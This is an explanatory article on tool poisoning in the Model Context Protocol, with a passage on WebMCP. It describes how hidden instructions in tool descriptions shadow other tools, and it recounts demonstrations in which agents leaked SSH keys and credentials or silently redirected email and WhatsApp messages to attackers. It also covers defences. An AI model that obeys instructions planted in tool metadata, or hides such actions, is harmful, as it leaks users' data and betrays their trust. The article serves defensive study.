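# Tool Poisoning in the Model Context Protocol: Prompt Injection Through Third-Party Tools

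## How an agent finds and uses third-party tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools, such as a search engine, a company database or an email account. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. An application that follows the standard can use any tool that also follows it, whoever wrote the tool. Tool poisoning exploits this openness. A tool's supplier writes an instruction into the tool's description, which the AI model reads to learn what the tool does. The model may then follow the instruction even though the user never gave it.

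The standard is widely used. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of its latest revision. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the directory for Claude, the company's assistant, holds more than 950 programs from tool suppliers, and that millions of people use them every day.

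### One request from start to finish

An agent is a language model inside an application that carries out the actions the model chooses. In MCP, that application is called the host, and it might be a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program, often written by a third party, that offers tools to the host. It may run on the user's machine or on someone else's. The host communicates with each server through a separate client, which is a component of the host. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers.

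Suppose a user has connected a server for tide tables and another for email, and asks when high water is at Whitby on Saturday. The host needs to know what tools it has, so it sends each server a request called `tools/list`. The tide server replies with a list of definitions, and one of them might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_tide_times",
  "title": "Tide times",
  "description": "Look up high and low water at a harbour.",
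  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "harbour": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the harbour" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Day, as YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["harbour", "date"]
  }
}
```

The input schema is a machine-readable form with blanks for the model to fill in: here a harbour and a date, both compulsory.

The host now places the definitions in the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. Anthropic's programming interface combines the tool definitions, some settings and any instructions from the application's developer into a single system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the start of the context. Its template puts the definitions before the developer's text. OpenAI also inserts the definitions into the system message, using a syntax it has trained its models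 on, and bills them as input.

With the definitions and the question in front of it, the model can answer directly or propose a call. It runs nothing itself. It names a tool and supplies arguments, and the host turns the proposal into a message for the tide server:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_tide_times",
    "arguments": { "harbour": "Whitby", "date": "2026-12-12" }
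  }
}
```

(A real request also includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities.) The server looks up the tides and returns a result, usually text. The host adds the result to the model's context, which already contains the tool definitions, the question and the proposed call, and runs the model again. The model then answers or proposes another call. In a long task, this loop may repeat many times.

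On every pass the model also processes the email server's definitions, even though the question has nothing to do with email. The protocol keeps the servers separate, but their descriptions all appear in the model's context. Shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool, depends on this shared context.

### Who writes each part, and who sees it

| Part | Who writes it | Who reads it |
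|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The application's developer | The model |
| Question | The user | The model |
| Tool name, description, input schema | The server's author | The model, and the user if the host displays them |
| Arguments of a call | The model | The server, and the user if the host displays them |
| Result | The server | The model, and the user if the host displays it |

The Model Context Protocol prescribes no particular user interface, so the host decides what the user sees. As part of its advice on human approval, the specification recommends that hosts make clear which tools the model can use and show the arguments before a call is sent. These recommendations do not include displaying the full description. A tool definition can also include a `title`, a readable name meant for display. A user may therefore see the title "Tide times" on a button while the model reads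 a paragraph-long description, written by the same author, that the user has never opened.

The remaining fields of a definition, all optional, are icons, an output schema that fixes the form of the result, and annotations, which are labels about the tool's behaviour, such as "read-only". Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each blank in the input schema can also have its own free-text description, as both do in the tide example. The model reads these descriptions too, so a reviewer who reads only the top-level `description` field misses some of the text that the model will see.

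A tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the servers' self-reported names may also be the same. The specification advises hosts that combine several servers to distinguish such tools, for example by putting a server identifier before each tool's name.

Honest tool descriptions often give the model instructions, so a reviewer cannot reject a description just because it contains them. Anthropic asks developers to state in the description what a tool does and when the model should use it. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), a design proposal that the protocol has since adopted, recommends using the description to tell the model how long a shopping basket lasts before it expires. The description is also a proper place to mention that one tool works only after another has run. A hostile instruction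 therefore sits among legitimate directions to the model.

### How the list of tools changes

A dynamic tool list is one that can change after the host has connected or the user has approved it. Most tool lists are dynamic to some degree.

The server's author can change the list of tools by releasing a new version. A server that declares support for change notifications should send them to any client that has asked for them. This is a recommendation, not a requirement, and a hostile author has good reason not to comply. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the notification contains only the name of the event, so the host has to request the whole list again to find out which tool changed and how. To detect changes reliably, a host must compare definitions itself, for example by pinning, which means storing a fingerprint of each approved definition.

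Users also change the list by adding servers. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about MCP's security since its first months, recalls an early worry in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (Willison, 2026) that letting people mix and match tools makes them responsible for preventing the theft of their own data. In a company, an administrator may choose the servers instead. Anthropic lets an administrator authorise a server once for the whole organisation, and employees then find it connected when they first log in. Some hosts also connect servers during a task. The Model Context Protocol guidance for hosts describes agents that start with a few servers and add others as needed, including servers that a skill file (a package of instructions for some task) lists as necessary.

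Tools can also be loaded on demand, which changes the definitions the model sees but not the servers' lists. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that definitions from five common workplace servers can fill about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before the agent has done any work. With tool search, the model at first sees only a search tool and any definitions the developer chose to keep visible. When it needs another tool, it searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the rest, and the interface expands the three to five best matches into full definitions. This typically reduces the tokens used by definitions by more than 85 per cent. OpenAI offers a similar feature and suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn.

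Loading tool descriptions on demand reduces the exposure on any one task, because a description that never enters the context cannot mislead the model. It also makes testing harder, because the model reads different descriptions on different tasks, and a test on one task may never load a harmful description that the agent would read on another.

WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a website offer structured tools to an agent in the browser (Google, 2026). Google has opened it to trial from Chrome 149. A browser has to visit a site to detect whether it offers tools, so the available tools can change as the agent moves from page to page.

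### What the revision of 28 July 2026 changed

Until the 2026 revision, a host and a remote server typically began with a handshake and then kept up a session, and the host attached the session's identifier to each later request. The revision removed the handshake and the session, so each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities. In Willison's side-by-side example, calling one tool used to take two web requests and now takes one.

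Alexander argued for dropping sessions because nobody could say what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, 90 per cent had no code of their own that referred to the session identifier.

The change affects tool lists because a list could previously vary within a session. In Alexander's example, a database server offers a tool called `connect_database`, and two more tools appear once the agent has called it. Under the new rules, a server's list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request, so the database server has to list all three tools from the start. The list may still change over time, and it may depend on the credentials sent with a request, so two users can see different tools.

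Hosts can now also keep a copy of the list. Each reply includes a lifetime in milliseconds, `ttlMs`, described in the Model Context Protocol change log as a "freshness hint", and a field that controls whether shared intermediaries may store the reply. The specification's example sets the lifetime to 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. Change notifications have moved to a single stream, on which a client must request each type it wants. A host that doesn't subscribe to list changes discovers them only when it next fetches the list.

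This helps anyone who reviews servers. A compliant server must return the same list to any two requests made at the same time with the same credentials, and it cannot add a tool partway through a conversation just because the agent called another one. A reviewer who signs in under a different account from the user's may still get a different list, even if both accounts have the same permissions. Servers can also break the rule, and a reviewer cannot tell from a reply whether the server followed it. Older behaviour will continue for a while, because Alexander's plan leaves servers that depend on sessions on the previous version until their developers convert them. Hosts that support both versions will use the old one with those servers.

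### Why a model may obey a description

Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user or developer that a model treats as an instruction. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes "SQL injection", an older attack in which someone types a database command into an input such as a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

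Language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection, as David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line asking for approval, the model receives the request and the hidden line as one run of text. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

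Developers label text in the context as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train models to rank these sources. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how those labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening. The probes classified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent under the correct labels, 83 per cent with no labels, and 85 per cent when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words, which showed that the model was relying on the style of the text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 per cent of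 the time where the probes measured the least confusion about the source and 70 per cent where they measured the most.

Tool descriptions are arguably a harder case than the web pages and messages in such experiments. A web page at least arrives with a label marking it as outside material, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI document that tool descriptions go into the system prompt beside the developer's own instructions. Even a model that respected every label would therefore have no label there to act on. The usual test of whether a model separates instructions from data doesn't settle how well it would handle tool descriptions. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building that separation into a model's architecture, uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. The testers add an unrelated instruction to one part or the other, and a model scores well if it obeys the addition when it is among the instructions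 and ignores it when it is among the data. A tool description doesn't fit wholly in either part, because it is outside material but the model has to follow the honest directions in it to use the tool.

Researchers usually report the outcome of such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of valid test cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Each study defines valid cases and success in its own way. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues gave agents a file of secrets and asked them to summarise a web page that contained an injection. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server, so failed attempts to comply did not count. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one, on which they succeeded 26 per cent of the time. A stronger attack on the same task succeeded 56 to 70 per cent of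 the time. The models were all OpenAI's, none newer than the GPT-5 family, and the absolute figures may not apply to current models. The gap between the two attacks is more useful, because it shows that a low rate may reflect a weak attack as easily as a robust model.

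## How one tool can change what the agent does with another

A model reads all its tool descriptions when it plans, and nothing limits a description's effect to its own tool. A sentence about how to send email can influence the model whether it appears in the mail tool's description or in a calculator's. Shadowing therefore works even if the calculator never runs.

*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows that a tool's description can influence an agent before the agent calls that tool. The firm's researchers falsely stated in a tool description that every command on the user's computer needed a certain prefix. The prefix gave everyone on the machine access to the user's home directory. The applications and models they tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools. The separation between servers did not prevent this, because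 the model applied an instruction from one server when it used tools from another.

There is also some evidence from inside the models. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. In ordinary calls, the model attended mostly to the user's question and the definition of the tool it was calling. When the poisoned description of a tool it did not call had prompted the call, the model attended strongly to that description and only weakly to the question. The researchers treat this as a useful correlation and do not claim to have explained the model's decision. Measuring attention requires access to the model's internals.

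A ban on tool descriptions that mention other tools would block some legitimate ones. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports a public mail server whose tool for listing messages directs the model to a second tool that marks them as handled. The ban would also have missed Trail of Bits' description, which misled the model about the computer's commands without mentioning another tool.

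### Where a server's text reaches the model

A server's text can reach the model through a tool's description, the parameter descriptions in its input schema, and the results it returns. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) write in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the tool description influences the model while it plans which tools to use, the schema while it fills in the arguments, and the result while it decides what to do next. The model can read the description and the schema from the start, because both arrive in the reply to `tools/list`, but they are most likely to affect different decisions.

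A hostile server that relies on results must first get the agent to call one of its tools, because a result arrives only after a call. The result's text then stays in the conversation, where it can affect later calls to other servers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, therefore counts hostile results as a form of shadowing. Hostile results are prompt injection but not tool poisoning, which works through metadata.

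A hostile tool result may come from someone with no connection to the server. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) describes a server that connects an agent to WhatsApp. Anyone can send the user a message containing instructions, and even a server that isn't malicious will pass it on to the agent. Checking who wrote a server helps with its descriptions and schemas, but not with text its tools fetch from strangers.

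Error messages are also tool results, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts pass them to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. Li and Gao built a tool that failed on purpose and returned an error for a missing piece of information. In most of their tests, the model then retrieved that information.

Some defences have the agent fix a plan before it reads anything untrusted, and a separate program then enforces limits on what the agent does. Tool descriptions weaken these defences because a planner that reads them has read third-party text before it has a plan. Wang and colleagues raise this objection against designs that depend on a trusted planner. For agents that plan first in this way, Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that permanently withdrawing the tools an injection could call, as soon as the agent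 first reads untrusted text, prevents the injection from adding leaks of its own. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection causes a single call, and it does not cover tool poisoning.

### The Cursor demonstrations of April 2025

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". The company, which develops security tools for agents, published it on 1 April with two experiments on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

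In the first experiment, the researchers connected a hostile server that offered a tool for adding two numbers, with a free-text note as a third argument. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read private files, put their contents in the note and not mention doing so. When the user asked for a simple addition, the agent read Cursor's MCP configuration file, which typically holds credentials for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. It then sent the contents of both files to the hostile server in the note.

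The second experiment used a trusted server that offered a tool for sending email and a hostile one that again offered an adding tool. This time the adding tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all mail to a particular address. The user asked the agent to email a named recipient and didn't ask for any arithmetic, but the agent sent the email to the attacker instead. The agent never mentioned the change of recipient in the interaction log, where the attacker's address appeared only in the arguments of the mail call.

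Invariant soon followed these with a WhatsApp demonstration, which Willison describes. A second server offered a harmless-looking fact-of-the-day tool and later replaced the tool's description with a hostile one (a rug pull). The new description made the agent change the recipient and text of outgoing WhatsApp messages, so that the message the user had asked for went to the attacker with the user's earlier messages included. The agent needed no separate call to send the stolen data.

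Invariant's report doesn't give the number of runs or failures, so its experiments show only that the attack can work. Li and Gao repeated the email attack on four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop) with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Desktop ran only the Claude model, so there were ten combinations of host and model, and they tried each one five times. The attack worked in most combinations on the first three hosts. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, as Li and Gao acknowledge, and all three models are now old, but the results show that shadowing was not limited to Cursor.

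### Extra calls and altered arguments

A poisoned tool description can make the agent place an extra call or alter the arguments of the intended call. *MindGuard* (Wang and colleagues) formally defines both cases. In the first, the model calls a tool unrelated to the user's request, as when it reads an SSH key after the user asked it to add two numbers. In the second, it calls the tool that the request requires but with the wrong arguments, as when it sends the user's email to the wrong address. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a large set of test cases for tool poisoning, includes both kinds and counts an attack as successful only when a legitimate tool carries out the harmful action.

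An extra call adds an entry to the log, often under a name that looks out of place. A user who asked for a sum may wonder why the agent opened a file, and a simple rule could block the call. If only an argument is altered, the names, number and order of the calls stay the same. If the user has given the agent permission to use the whole email tool, that permission also covers a message sent to the wrong address.

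To catch the change, someone has to compare A′ with A, and usually nobody has written A down. The user's request is in ordinary language and may leave details to the model. If the request names only "Dana", the model has to supply an address, and an attacker's address can look like the result of a lookup. Three of the four hosts that Li and Gao tested also showed short summaries by default, so the user saw that an email had been sent but not where it went.

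The consequences can be just as hard to notice. When an agent redirects an email, the intended recipient may eventually ask where it is. *MCP-38* lists a variant in which the agent instead adds a blind-copy recipient, so the intended recipient still gets the email and neither they nor the user has reason to suspect a problem.

### A mail server and a calculator

Consider an agent with two connected servers. The mail server, which the user has good reason to trust, offers `send_email`. The calculator server offers `add`, and its author has hidden an instruction about email addresses in the description. The user writes: "Send Thursday's minutes to dana@example.com." An agent that ignored the hidden instruction would propose a call with these arguments:

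```json
{
  "to": "dana@example.com",
  "subject": "Thursday's minutes",
  "body": "..."
}
```

The misled agent proposes this instead:

```json
{
  "to": "records@example.net",
  "subject": "Thursday's minutes",
  "body": "..."
}
```

The table shows what each party can see along the way.

| Step | User | Host | Model | Mail server | Calculator server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host fetches the tool lists | Server names, and descriptions if the host displays them | Both lists in full | Nothing yet | A request for its list | A request for its list |
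| The user asks | The request | The request and both lists | The request and both lists | Nothing | Nothing |
| The model proposes a call | The tool's name, and its arguments if the host displays them | The call, with the wrong address | The call, with the wrong address | Nothing | Nothing |
| The host runs the call | A sign that the tool is running, if the host displays one | The call, with the wrong address | Nothing new | The call, with the wrong address | Nothing |
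| The result comes back | The agent's report that it has sent the email | The result | The result | The result it returned | Nothing |

The calculator server does nothing after the first step. It receives no tool calls, so a record of its traffic would contain only one routine request for a list of tools. The attacker collects the minutes from an ordinary mailbox, outside MCP.

The mail server, the only trusted server here, receives a well-formed request from a user who is entitled to send mail. It cannot detect that the address is wrong because servers do not receive the conversation, including what the user wrote.

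The host is the natural place to check automatically that the finished call matches the user's request. Only the host and the model have both, and the attacker has misled the model. The user can also compare the two, but only if the host displays the full address and the user reads it.

An extra call would look different in the same set-up. Suppose the mail server also offers a tool for searching the mailbox, and the hidden instruction makes the agent search for old invoices before it sends the minutes. The mail server would then receive a search as well as a message, while the calculator server would still receive nothing. The log would contain an entry unrelated to the user's request.

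### When two tools have the same name

Tools can also interfere with each other, often by accident, when they share a name. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 servers and found name collisions between 775 tools. The most common shared name was `search`, used by 32 servers. When names collide, OpenAI's kit for building agents stops with an error, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a unique identifier to each name.

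An identifier helps only if the host uses it when running the call. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers that each offered `send_email`. Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name, and the model correctly chose the second server's tool. But Cursor always ran the first server's tool, because it ignored the prefix when running the call and took the first match in its list of tools. That list followed the order of the servers in a configuration file. Li and Gao reported this to Cursor, which classed it as a functional issue.

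A model that resists hostile instructions is no protection against this kind of collision, because the model does nothing wrong. The host has to either keep track of which server a tool belongs to until the call has run or refuse duplicate names. Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, refuses duplicates when it registers tools, which blocked the 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 attack scenarios in which the hostile server reused a trusted tool's name. For five other frameworks, the researchers had to merge the servers' tool lists themselves, because the software otherwise failed or dropped one of the two definitions.

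Neither remedy stops shadowing, since `add` and `send_email` have different names. With either remedy, a model can still confuse similar names. Microsoft's survey found tools called `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`.

### What the attack needs

The minutes can be misdirected only if the calculator server is connected, its text reaches a model, the model complies, and the agent has a tool that can misdirect them. A defender can try to prevent any of these conditions.

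A hostile server usually gets connected because somebody chose it, but the attack sequence in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) also covers an attacker who takes over a legitimate server the user already has. Anyone who approves a server therefore has to consider who controls it now and who might later, as well as what its descriptions currently contain.

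Trail of Bits advises users to disable servers they don't currently need, which keeps those servers' tool descriptions out of the model's context. A host could also run the calculator in a separate conversation that has no mail tool and pass back only the number. If the host loads tools on demand, a language model may choose which ones to load. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested such a router, a general-purpose model prompted to pick tools, and found that a poisoned description could steer it completely. Keeping a description from the main model is therefore not enough if another model reads it and decides what the main model will see.

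Models vary widely in how often they comply. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of July 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0.4 to 49.7 per cent across 18 models. Compliance does no damage if the call cannot run. In the same tests, the AG2 framework rarely completed the outgoing requests that its models proposed, and none of those requests reached the server the researchers had set up to receive stolen data.

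The tool that does the damage can be built into the host rather than supplied by an MCP server. In Invariant's first experiment, the agent read files on the user's machine and sent their contents out through the adding tool's free-text argument. Disconnecting a mail server would not have prevented this. A defender listing what an agent can misuse has to include the host's built-in abilities and treat every argument sent to a third-party tool as a possible data leak.

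## Choosing between tool calls and free use of web pages

Someone who wants an agent to shop for them can connect it to a tool or let it read the shop's web pages and click or type as a person would. Using the web pages requires no third-party tool descriptions, so it avoids tool poisoning, but it exposes the agent to everything written on them, including text by strangers. The main security argument for tools is that they limit the damage a misled agent can do.

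### What a host can check before an action

The host receives the tool's name and arguments before each call runs, so it can check them against a rule, refuse the call or record it. A host that allows `add_to_basket` and forbids `place_order` doesn't need to understand the shop or trust the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends this kind of control, in which application code checks every tool call against the logged-in user's permissions.

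A click may reach the host in this form:

```json
{ "action": "click", "x": 612, "y": 418 }
```

A click at a given pair of coordinates might enlarge a photograph or spend £400. The host can look up what lies at that point and find a button labelled "Continue", but the site's owner wrote the label, and the site's code determines what the button does. To judge the click, the host has to interpret the page, which is untrusted text and may have misled the model.

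The host can still restrict which sites a browsing agent opens and inspect the web requests that its clicks send. But someone would have to write a rule for recognizing orders on each shop's site and revise it whenever the shop changed its code. Eriksen, a security researcher interviewed by Fortune (2025), called AI browsers "fundamentally risky" because users delegate authority to a system with no clear permission model.

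### The bound

Let T be the set of tools the agent can call, A(t) the arguments that the host permits for a tool t, and E(t, a) everything that could happen when that tool runs with arguments a. The possible effects of one call are then:

**D(tools) = the union of E(t, a) over every t in T and every a in A(t)**

For page interaction, let O be the set of sites the agent can reach and P(o) everything that the user's logged-in session can do on site o. The possible effects are:

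**D(pages) = the union of P(o) over every o in O**

If the agent can act only through these tools, even an attacker who fully controls the model cannot cause an effect outside D(tools), because the host rejects every other call. The bound is attractive because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists attack. Expected damage depends on how often attacks succeed and how much harm each success does. The bound limits that harm but doesn't make the model harder to mislead, so it doesn't reduce how often attacks succeed.

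D(tools) is also not always the smaller set. A company's refund tool can do things that no page on its public website allows. *MCP-38* warns that a misled agent can use its tools to delete files, send emails or modify databases, and that the user may be unable to undo any of these actions. The bound is useful when T and A(t) are narrow enough for someone to list the worst outcomes and accept them.

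An agent usually makes many calls in one task, and a sequence of calls can do more harm than any of them would do alone. The bound for the task therefore has to cover every sequence of permitted calls.

### Five items in a basket

Suppose a shop offers an agent this tool:

```json
{
  "name": "add_to_basket",
  "description": "Add a product to the shopping basket.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
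    "properties": {
      "product_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$" },
      "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5 }
    },
    "required": ["product_id", "quantity"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema permits only a six-digit product number and a quantity from one to five. An agent can still add fifty items to the basket by making ten calls. To limit the basket to five items, the host or the shop has to keep a running total and refuse any call that would exceed the limit. The host also has to check the arguments against the schema or rely on the shop to do so, because the schema doesn't block invalid calls by itself.

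Suppose a stranger has hidden an instruction in a product review. An agent that browses the shop reads the review on the page, while an agent that uses tools may read it in the result of a product search. Either agent might obey the instruction, but they can do very different things next. In this example, the browsing agent is logged in and can reach the user's address and payment settings.

| What the attacker wants | Agent with search and basket tools | Agent browsing the shop |
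|---|---|---|
| The wrong items in the basket | Possible, up to five | Possible, up to the shop's own limit |
| An order paid for with the saved card | No tool does this | Possible, unless the shop asks the user for further proof of identity |
| Delivery to another address | No tool does this | Possible |
| The user's home address and past orders | No tool reads them | Possible |
| Those details published in a review | No tool does this | Possible |

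At worst, the first agent puts five unwanted items in the basket, which the user can remove before paying. The second agent could send goods to a stranger at the user's expense.

Much of this difference comes from the login. If the same browsing agent were logged out and had no stored card, it could fill a basket but couldn't pay for it. A `buy` tool that accepted any product, price and address would be about as dangerous as the logged-in browser. Tools help because they make it easy to grant a small part of an account's powers, whereas a website usually grants a logged-in visitor all of them.

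### Where the bound weakens

The structure of a tool call limits what the agent can do, but not what a server can write to the model. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a tool description. An attacker can therefore mislead an agent even when the host's tools are well defined.

The bound becomes very loose when a tool runs arbitrary code. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, gives a harmless example that involved no attacker. He gave Claude Code a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar, asked it to look for the cause in the software his project relied on, and left his computer. When he came back, the agent had opened his ordinary Firefox browser and gone to the dialog with the scrollbar. It then opened Safari. He had not told it to use a browser and hadn't thought it could control one. The agent had done at least some of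 this through its command-line tool, with a short program that listed the open windows. In the notation above, T contained a command-line tool that was permitted to run any command, so D(tools) covered most of what Willison's user account could do, including using his browser.

A tool that drives a browser removes the distinction between tool calls and free use of web pages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing report released with the model, Anthropic gives its models "computer use tools" to test their use of graphical interfaces. The click shown earlier could be the argument of a properly formed tool call. A reviewer therefore can't infer the size of D(tools) just from the fact that an agent "uses tools".

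Free-text fields are a less obvious way for data to leak. If a tool asks the agent to choose one of eight delivery slots, each choice can reveal at most three bits to the shop. If the tool also has a box for delivery notes, the agent can put the user's private messages there. The host can check that the note is text under 200 characters, but it can't easily check that the text belongs there. Email bodies, search queries and comments have the same problem.

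The bound also depends on what a tool's code does, which may be more than its description states. A hostile author can write a tool called `get_weather` that also does something else, and honest authors make mistakes with similar results. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that MCPGuard, an automated scanner, found recurring flaws in MCP servers, including path traversal, in which a tool meant for one folder accepts a file path that leads outside it. Other flaws let a stranger run code on the server without logging in. A host can enforce A(t), but it has to trust or inspect the server to know E(t, a).

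Tools that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. Suppose one tool reads the user's past orders but can't change anything, and another posts product reviews but has no access to private data. An agent with both can publish the orders, because it can use the result of one call as an argument of the next. Anthropic notes that any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed. The tools may come from different suppliers, each offering something reasonable, so whoever connects them has to assess the combination.

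### WebMCP as a test case

WebMCP, the proposed browser standard, brings tool calls to web pages. Google and Microsoft are driving the design, according to Lafon's (2026) update to its review entry at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web.

Google's main argument for WebMCP is reliability. An agent that operates a page has to work out what each button and field is for, and it has many chances to guess wrong in a long task. With WebMCP, the site declares the purpose, for example by registering a tool called `checkout` or `filter_results`. Its developers can write the tool in JavaScript or add annotations to an existing HTML form. The tool runs in the page, where the user can watch it. Google also expects this to make agents more efficient and accurate. It does not list limiting the damage from a misled agent among its main reasons, though a site can ask the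 user to confirm a purchase.

WebMCP can limit damage when the site is honest and the hostile text comes from someone else. A shop could offer the basket tool from the example, and a hostile review could then do no more than fill the basket. This works only if the host takes away the agent's ability to click. Google describes WebMCP as a "progressive enhancement", meaning a developer can add it to a site that already works without it. If an agent uses the shop's tools for some steps and its pages for the rest, the possible damage is D(tools) together with D(pages).

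A tool's name and schema offer little protection when the site itself is hostile, because the site's own code runs behind them. The site could already misuse whatever the user had stored with it, but the agent adds information and authority from elsewhere. Huang (2025), in the Microsoft presentation *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, assumes that a browser agent can inherit the user's identity, know the user's browsing history and payment details, and carry context from one site to another.

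Huang identifies tool descriptions and tool results as routes for prompt injection, as in MCP, and adds a third route in the opposite direction, in which an attacker uses an agent to send harmful input to a site's tool. For example, instructions planted on one site might target a bank's password-reset tool. For a browser agent, T includes the tools of every site it can use during the task, so its bound can grow with each added site.

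Another of Huang's examples involves no injection. A clothes shop could offer a tool that searches for dresses by size and price, but also takes the customer's age, her location and whether she is pregnant. An agent that knows the answers may fill in every field to be helpful, which lets the shop build a profile of the customer without her consent. Every argument would fit the schema, so a host that wants to prevent this has to check whether the tool needs the information, as well as whether the call is valid.

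In the presentation, Huang also questions how much a tool's name reveals. A shop's `finalizeCart` tool, for example, could either show the final basket or complete the purchase. If the user only wanted to see the basket and the agent completes the purchase, the agent and the shop can each blame the other. Huang notes that this is not really a security concern, but it matters to the argument for tool calls. A host can refuse `finalizeCart` more easily than it can interpret a click, but someone has to find out what the shop's code does before deciding whether the host should refuse.

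Chrome's guidance of June 2026 accepts that the model may fail. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises people who build agents that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, and separates fixed rules from defences that work only some of the time. Among the fixed rules are:

- limit the agent to sites relevant to the user's task, which makes O smaller;
- reject any tool result that exceeds a set length;
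- assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly state otherwise, and ask the user to confirm when necessary.

The less certain defences include classifiers that scan tool descriptions and results for instructions, and "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it as data. A host can wrap the text in special tags, which adds little text, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can escape them. Chrome's alternative is to encode the text in Base64, which writes data in a limited set of characters. This prevents the escape but makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode and read the text, so neither method stops it from following instructions there.

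Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that website developers use three annotations. `untrustedContentHint` marks results that may contain text from outsiders, such as reviews. `consequentialHint` marks actions such as booking travel or transferring money, and `readOnlyHint` marks tools that change nothing. Honest sites can use these to show an agent where to take more care. But a hostile site can label a purchase as read-only, so Chrome's advice to rely on a clear annotation goes too far when the host has no reason to trust the site. Even a true read-only label doesn't make a tool safe to share. Chrome's example of a read-only tool returns a user's favourite products, which reveals something about that user.

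The browser limits which sites can offer or reach WebMCP tools. By default, a page embedded from another site cannot register tools, and other sites can't see or use a site's tools unless its developer names those sites in a list called `exposedTo`. These limits don't control what an agent does with a tool it is allowed to use.

Chrome also suggests limiting each tool description to 500 characters and each result to 1,500. Short descriptions are quicker to review, but these limits are only recommendations, and a hostile instruction may fit within them.

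WebMCP is still a draft, and its security work is recent. Di Maio pointed out on a W3C mailing list that in February 2026 the specification's security section contained only a note linking to a separate document. According to W3C TAG's *Incubation*, one participant in the W3C's design review predicted, "This will be exploited". Experiments in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) support that worry. Some parts of a tool's metadata influenced an agent's choice of tool more than others, and a page could replace its tools during a task.

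Participants in the same W3C discussion considered putting the extra information in the accessibility tree, the version of a page that browsers prepare for screen readers. They noted that some developers already put text for agents into accessibility labels, where most sighted visitors never see it. An agent that reads pages instead of calling tools may therefore read text that the user can't see.

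### Whether agents are misled less often through tools

Tool calls limit how much damage an attack can do. They would have a second advantage if attacks also succeeded less often against agents that used them, and some developers' test results are relevant to this question.

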